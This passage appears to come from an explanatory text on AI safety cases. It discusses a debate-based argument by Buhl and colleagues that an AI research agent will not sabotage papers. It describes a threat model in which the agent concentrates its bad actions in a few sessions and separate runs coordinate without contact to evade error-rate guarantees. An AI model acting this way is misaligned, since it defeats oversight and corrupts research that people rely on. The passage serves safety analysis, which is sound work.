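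Continued training supports the third claim. The system debates every answer it gives, and the developers retrain it at regular intervals. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

The fourth claim depends on how the agent's errors are spread across sessions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and it needs ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. If the errors are independent, about one session in nine million will have ten or more. But a limit on the average error rate doesn't make errors independent. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine sessions out of ten and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same error rate, and could sabotage a tenth of its papers. The developers therefore need evidence that the agent can't concentrate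 its errors in the sessions where they matter. Resetting the datacentre helps, but Buhl and colleagues note that separate runs might still coordinate without any contact, because they all use the same model.

One sabotaged paper would refute the claim that a system never fails, but not the claim that it rarely fails. To refute the weaker claim, a critic would need to collect enough bad papers to show that the failure rate is too high. The weaker claim also gives readers less assurance about a particular paper, because they learn only that the system's papers are seldom wrong. The advantage for developers is that the weaker claim can still be true if a judge occasionally makes a mistake.

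In high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm, the third and fourth claims both fail. Retraining comes too late if the first bad action causes the disaster. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting the system generate many candidate actions and debating them before it carries one out, but they expect this to only partly repair the fourth claim. They hope the remaining errors will tend to be harmless, but they offer no evidence for this yet.

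*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases in general for departing from the practice of industries that have long used them. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at release. The debate sketch is partly an exception, since it includes the design of the datacentre and training that continues during use. But it is a plan for an argument that no developer can make yet, and Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques.
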